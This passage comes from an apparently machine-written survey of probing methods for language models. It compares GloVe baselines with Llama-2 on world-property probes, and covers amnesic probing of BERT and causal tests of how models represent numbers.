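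Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe for part-of-speech tags scored 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained layer built on the same character vectors. But selectivity was higher for ELMo (31.4) than for the untrained layer (20.6), so the probe on ELMo evidently relied less on recognising individual words and more on something ELMo had learned. ELMo's number vectors could likewise contain learned information even where an untrained network scores as well.

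### Static vectors as a floor for larger models

GloVe can also serve as a baseline for probes of larger models. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to predict the coordinates of places, and dates such as the year a historical figure died, from the internal vectors of the language model Llama-2. They described such information as the basic ingredients of a world model. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated two of these tests with static vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each name.

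On the full data, averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The published figures for Llama-2 are 0.88 to 0.91 and 0.79 to 0.84. Barenholtz also tried entity vectors, which are static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, so that each place or person has its own. The table covers only names with an entity vector:

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
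|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Entity vectors do about as well as Llama-2 on year of death, without any processing of context. The comparison favours them because they come from Wikipedia, like the data, and already separate people who share a name, while Llama-2 receives only the name.

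Most of Llama-2's lead over averaged word vectors comes from placing things in the right country or century. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country would give an R² of 0.96 or 0.97, higher than any of the vectors reached. All of the vectors did poorly at ordering people within a century by year of death. Words associated with a country or era could explain this pattern, since they apply to everything in the group and contain little information about positions within it.

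Barenholtz then held out whole continents, training each probe on four and testing it on the fifth. Probes on every kind of vector did worse than predicting the mean. With whole periods held out, R² was −0.11 for GloVe and 0.19 for Llama-2. The errors resemble those of the number probes. Llama-2's median error was 97 to 133 years when the held-out period lay between others, but 337 years when it was the latest one, 1815 to 2021. That period is about as long as the middle ones, so the error was probably larger because the period is at the end of the range.

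Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding can't establish that language models have a model of the world, which leaves open whether they do. The same reasoning applies to numbers. A linear probe on GloVe already has an R² of about 0.99 for integers up to 999, so a similar score from a large language model wouldn't show that it encodes anything GloVe lacks. Kadlčík and colleagues recovered the exact integer, which is more demanding, but a fair comparison would require running their probe on GloVe too.

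### Information that a model doesn't use

A model can contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense was the same in every example, it couldn't help the models choose an answer.

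They froze the trained models and probed their sentence vectors for tense, using new sentences. For a model that adds up word vectors, the probe was 82.2 percent accurate, where chance is 50 percent. Its accuracy was 82.4 percent when the same model had been trained on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors that the models started with. In a separate comparison on the full data, starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 84 to 60 percent.

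Models can also pick up useless information during training, so GloVe isn't its only source. In an artificial task, a model had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Half of the strings had a "c" inserted at random, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, especially when the model's vectors were large.

NAQANet also received GloVe vectors, so a probe could find number sizes in its input whether or not the model used them to compare field goals. Replacing the number vectors lowered the model's scores, so its answers depended on them, but the replacement changed everything in each vector, not just the information about size.

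Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a more precise test, which removes one property from a model's vectors and measures the effect on its output. Elazar had earlier led the work that collected measurements from the web. If a linear probe finds a property along a direction $w$, the method replaces each vector $x$ with

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

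The dot product of $w$ and $x'$ is always 0, so this probe can no longer tell the vectors apart. Other directions may still encode the property, so the method trains a new probe on the altered vectors, removes the direction that probe uses, and repeats until a probe does no better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions.

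They applied this to BERT's final vectors and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, with the word itself visible in the input. All figures are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right before removal | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
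| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

A probe could detect where phrases start with 85 percent accuracy, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, the removal lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. They suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers but no longer use it by the end.

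Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase starts show that a property can be unimportant even when a probe can read it. The large effects should also be interpreted with caution, because removing the 45 tags meant removing 585 of BERT's 768 directions. BERT's accuracy returned to 92.7 percent when the researchers supplied the correct tags and retrained the output layer, which suggests that the missing tags caused most of the loss.

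Number information can also be easy for a probe to read and still be of little practical use. Deng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the number in a financial sentence from the sentence's vector. The probes did better on BERT-like embedding models than on those built from large language models, but the BERT-like models were worse at matching questions such as "above 200" to the right answers.

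Good evidence that a model uses size information would be an experiment in which changing only that information produces a matching change in the answer, while a random change of the same strength does not. Zhu and colleagues partly did this by shifting Mistral-7B's vectors, which in one case raised the answer to 2936 + 3519 from 6,455 to 12,515. But they counted any larger answer as a success, so the test shows an effect on the answer's size. It doesn't show that the model reads a specific value. They also found that a probe could recover the first number at every later position in the question, although replacing the vectors of the ordinary words there had almost no effect on the answer.

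*Beyond the Readout* (2026) comes closer to this standard. It splits a model's internal vector, taken while the model is writing a number, into a part that determines the current digit and a part that holds the number's identity. Swapping in a different number's identity left the current digit mostly unchanged, but the units digit written later matched the new number. Changes taken from unrelated numbers did not have this effect.
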